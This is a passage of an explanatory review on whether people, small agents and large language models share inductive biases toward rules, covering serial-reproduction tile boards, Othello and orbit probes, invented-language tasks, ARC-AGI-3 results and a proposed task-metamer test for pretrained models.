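Later work by the group suggests that the boards people produce depend on how the experimenter asks for them. In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) used serial reproduction, which resembles the game of telephone. In one condition, each participant looked at a 7 by 7 board for five seconds and recreated it from memory for the next person. In the other, one participant described the board in words and the next drew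 a board from the description. The team recruited 348 people and ran 100 chains of ten boards in each condition, using the same random starting boards for both.

The chains with descriptions often produced checkerboards, squares and stripes, while those without produced patterns that are harder to put into words. The descriptions also made the boards simpler on three measures of complexity. In theory, adding descriptions should make no difference in the long run if people have the same expectations when they look at a board and when they read about one. Kumar and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the two sets of expectations are partly separate.

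Ten steps may be too few to show where the chains would settle, though. Boards changed more from step to step in the chains with language, so those chains may simply have moved further from their random starts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains would help check this.

They ran the same two kinds of chain with GPT-4 and found that adding language changed its boards less than it changed people's. They suggest that GPT-4 relies on language-like representations even when it works from images. But in the picture-only task, people had to remember the board, while GPT-4 had to transcribe an image of it as ones and zeros. A model that transcribed perfectly would always pass on the starting board unchanged, and the chain would reveal nothing about its inductive bias. The differences between GPT-4's boards may therefore partly come from errors in reading the image.

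The 500 boards in the 2022 study are therefore one of several possible samples of people's expectations. If Kumar and colleagues had collected their boards through descriptions, the agent trained on human language might have had an even larger advantage on them.

### Other ways to instil them

In a related method, which McCoy and Griffiths call inductive bias distillation, the researcher expresses the desired bias as a prior distribution over tasks, samples many tasks from it, and has a network meta-learn on them. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the method to simple logical concepts, such as "the first feature is 0 and the third is 1". It trains a network on 10,000 sampled tasks and compares the network's judgements with people's.

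By this logic, the original 2022 agent should have acquired people's bias without any descriptions, since its training boards were sampled from people's expectations and it meta-learned on them for a million games. Yet it did better on the control boards, possibly because 500 training boards were too few. The agent played each one about 2,000 times, so training did little to favor strategies that would work on new boards. A written prior can supply as many new tasks as training requires, but it contains only what the researcher believes people expect.

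An experimenter could combine the two approaches. DreamCoder already makes up new boards from its learned subroutines to train its search network, and the agent could practise on many of these, with no descriptions to predict. If it then did better on new human-elicited boards than on the control boards, the original agent probably failed because it had too few examples, and language would not be necessary to correct the failure.

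## Does the contrast hold for current large models?

Nobody appears to have published a task-metamer experiment on a large language model or a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text), so the answer isn't known. Kumar and colleagues limit their conclusion to "many artificial neural agents", and they tested only small networks trained from scratch. Their later study with GPT-4 doesn't answer the question either, because GPT-4 only redrew boards and did not play the tile game.

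Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 ask similar questions about newer or larger networks. Most of them lack a matched control.

### How a network extrapolates from a small dataset

Vafa and colleagues, whose transformer predicted orbits without producing Newton's law, also devised a more general test called the inductive-bias probe. One version uses the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They first trained networks to predict the next move in 20 million games. They then made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset they gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, so two sequences leading to the same position always had the same label. They trained a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and recorded the labels it gave to new sequences.

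A position that the copy has not seen has no correct label, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy. A network that generalises by position should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same position, and should often give different labels to sequences that reach different positions. Vafa and colleagues score each tendency on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

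The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training had therefore not given the transformer a bias towards positions, even though its most probable next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. In the other four types of network, training raised the first score and lowered the second.

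The networks seem to have learned which moves were legal. They were more likely to confuse two different positions when both allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's second score was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Pairs with the same legal moves resemble task metamers, because the two positions match in what the training task required but differ in the underlying board.

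Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models of 2025. For each of five simulated solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the other values, and most of their predictions were poor. But the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so people might not have thought of Newton's law either. No people did the task for comparison.

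Two later studies dispute the orbit result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the network's weights unchanged, and fitted only a weighted sum of its internal activity to the true forces. On new solar systems, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the force, compared with 0.05 after full retraining. A weighted sum of the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force considerably easier to recover.

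Liu and colleagues blame the way the transformer's input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The symbols did not show which bins were next to each other, and the transformer learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out the distances that Newton's law requires.

Internò and colleagues show that information about force was present in the network, but not that the network relies on it when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether it does. Still, both criticisms matter for testing a large model with metamers, because retraining the model on boards could change its biases, and an awkward format could hide a pattern it would otherwise recognise.

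### Invented languages

A language model learns strong associations among words and letters from its training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that conflict with those associations. They described invented languages in plain English, gave no example answers, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each model. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen3 (with and without step-by-step reasoning), OLMo-2 and Llama-3, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

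One comparison used two prompts containing the same list of rare letter pairs. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story, while the other described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The listed pairs made up a median of 57 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's new-language stories and 0.2 per cent in its English ones. If the model had simply repeated what it had just read, these figures would have been similar. Llama-3, the only model without instruction training, showed no reliable difference. The prompts also differed in other wording, so this is not a perfect control.

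The hardest tasks required translating between two invented languages. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copies the ending gets the tense wrong. There were about 15 such constraints. Every model came closer to the right answer than random strings did, and Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly.

Another translation task had about 17 constraints, and its answer shared no characters with the prompt. A score of 1 meant that a response had the same short character sequences as the answer. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 had 0.

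These results are good evidence that some language models can follow an unfamiliar rule even when familiar text patterns favor a different output. The models did worse as the required output became less like ordinary text, so familiar patterns still influenced them. But the prompt included every rule, whereas the tile game tests whether players look for a rule without being told one. A model could follow instructions well and still favor statistical regularities when it has only examples to learn from.

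A Brown University study is closer to the tile game in this respect, because its models had to infer logical rules from examples. The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* reports that they did about as well as people. Similar success would not by itself show that people and models inferred the rules in the same way.

### The same tasks for people, monkeys and networks

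In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 pretrained networks with macaques, American children and adults, and Tsimane people, an indigenous group in Bolivia. Each task was to choose the option that matched a sample. The match depended on the meaning of pictures in one task, how regular a shape was in another, and relations between items in a third.

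As the tasks became more abstract, the networks and the monkeys made choices less like those of adults. Yet the networks' internal representations shared some structure with those of all the human groups. How closely a network resembled people depended on its architecture, size and training, including whether it had learned from language.

The task on shape regularity is directly relevant to the tile studies, because people's familiarity with regular shapes could explain much of their advantage on rule-generated boards. Li and colleagues' results suggest that large-scale training does not automatically give a network the same sensitivity to regularity as people. But the comparison uses the same tasks for every species and network, and has no second set with the rule removed. A network could choose differently from adults because it lacks the abstract concept, or because it gives more weight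 to some other feature of the pictures.

A model can also resemble people without being good at a task, and its overall accuracy would not reveal the resemblance. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) compared language models' accuracy on each of eight abstract patterns with people's. Phi-4, a small model, got only 32 per cent of the answers right, but its accuracy across the patterns had a correlation of 0.78 with people's. With only eight patterns, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96.

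### ARC-AGI-3

Current models can at least work out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 per cent in March 2026 and 7.78 per cent in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's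 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). It scored 100 per cent on the adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

In the standard setup, only the model's own notes carry over from one request to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score on the standard setup may therefore reflect poor record-keeping more than a failure to find rules.

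ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. A player who needs only a few dozen actions has little chance to learn a game's statistics from scratch, whereas the small agents had long practice.

But a model may have learned many regularities in training, for example that touching a coloured object affects other objects of that colour. A player that had learned enough of these could solve many games without working out exactly how each one operates. The ARC Prize Foundation guards against memorised answers by using hidden tasks for its top scores, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains for earlier versions of the benchmark. But hidden tasks can still share design patterns with public ones.

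A matched control would help distinguish players who have worked out a game's rule from those who know only the general effect of its buttons, which the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone cannot do. Suppose that pressing a button lengthens a bar by one cell for every red square on the screen. In the control game, the screens look the same and the bar grows by the same amount on average, but an arbitrary table determines the growth for each screen. A player who has worked out the connection with red squares would do much better in the original game, while a player who knows only that buttons lengthen bars would do about equally well in both.

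The models' notes and programs are better evidence. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions should follow. When it could also run code, it wrote programs to solve mazes and to check its predictions against what happened.

Zeng and colleagues make this the basis of their system. The model has to write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against past moves, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with the system and 13.33 per cent without it. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) took a similar approach with a smaller open model, which keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56 per cent.

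If a model plans its moves with a program that states the rule, the rule guides its play. These systems are therefore direct evidence that models can find and use explicit rules. They are weaker evidence about inductive bias, because the designers required the models to look for rules. GPT-6 Astra chose what to put in its notes, so the notes come closer to showing what it does by default. An experimenter could test whether the notes affect its play by changing one rule in them and seeing whether the next moves change to match.

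### A metamer test for a pretrained model

A large model can learn from examples in its prompt, so researchers can give it either rule-generated boards or controls without changing its weights. The tile agents needed separate training for each. Prompting also avoids the damage that Internò and colleagues attribute to retraining.

A suitable board could have 3 rows and 8 columns. The experimenter colours a 3 by 3 block on the left by tossing coins and leaves the next two columns blue. The block on the right is the left one turned a quarter-turn clockwise, with red and blue exchanged. For the control, the experimenter shuffles the nine tiles of the right-hand block. Here a dot is a blue tile:

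```
rule-generated         control
R R . . . R R .        R R . . . R . R
. R . . . R . .        . R . . . R R .
. . . . . R R R        . . . . . R R .
```

In both sets, each block looks like coin tosses and every board has nine red tiles. Two blue columns separate the blocks, so no chain of three tiles can touch both, and the two sets therefore have exactly the same averages for all three statistics from the tile studies. The sets differ only in how the two blocks are related.

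The player sees three complete rule-generated boards, then the left side of a new one, and predicts the nine tiles on the right. The table gives the expected accuracy of three imaginary players. The first considers only turns, flips and colour exchanges of the whole block. The second looks for links between single tiles, such as "the top right tile is always the opposite of the top left one", and takes a majority vote among the links that fit all three examples. The third knows only that there are nine red tiles, and gives every tile on the right the colour that must be more common there.

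| Player | Rule-generated board | Control board, without warning | Rule-generated board with 4 by 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block | Nearly 100% | 56% | Nearly 100% |
| Single tiles | 75% | 53% | 60% at best |
| Red count | 64% | 64% | 60% |

After three examples, the whole-block player has a single candidate left more than 99 per cent of the time, while the single-tile player still has an average of two false links for every true one. After a dozen examples, nearly all the false links would be gone, and the single-tile player would also score close to 100 per cent on boards of the original size. The experimenter therefore has to use few examples or test larger blocks, where the links between particular tiles no longer apply.

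One rule is not enough, because it may have been in a model's training data. A program could generate dozens of new rules at test time by combining turns, flips, colour exchanges and row swaps. Operations such as a quarter-turn would still be familiar to people and models, but neither could have memorised the answers. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses related generators, which keep a rule fixed while varying colours, positions and sizes. They can also change one visible property, such as grid size, without changing the rule. A metamer keeps the appearance and removes the rule, so the two methods would complement each other.

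The controls should also come from more than one source. Besides the shuffled boards, one set could come from a masked-prediction network and another from people who fill in hidden tiles. Before playing a board from one of these sets, the player would see three examples from that set. If a model outperformed people only on the network's boards, it would probably be because the model resembles that network.

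People and models should get the same examples and instructions. The instructions should not mention a rule, since that would encourage both to look for one. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so the model should have neither in the main comparison. The model should see the boards both as text and as images, and should copy some of them out, so that errors in reading the boards can be separated from failures to find the pattern. Testing the model with and without step-by-step reasoning would show whether it needs that reasoning to find the rule.

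The strongest evidence that a model uses the rule would be near-perfect accuracy after three examples, a fall to about 56 per cent on unannounced controls, and continued success with larger blocks. If people showed the same pattern, the contrast between people and the small agents would not extend to that model, at least for rules of this kind. Accuracy of about 64 per cent on both kinds of board would count against rule use, provided the model could read the boards and people found the rule under the same conditions. Success on small blocks that did not carry over to larger ones would also count against it.

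A model might also find the rule only when the instructions mention one, while people find it either way. That would suggest that the model and people differ in inductive bias, even though they are equally able to use the rule.
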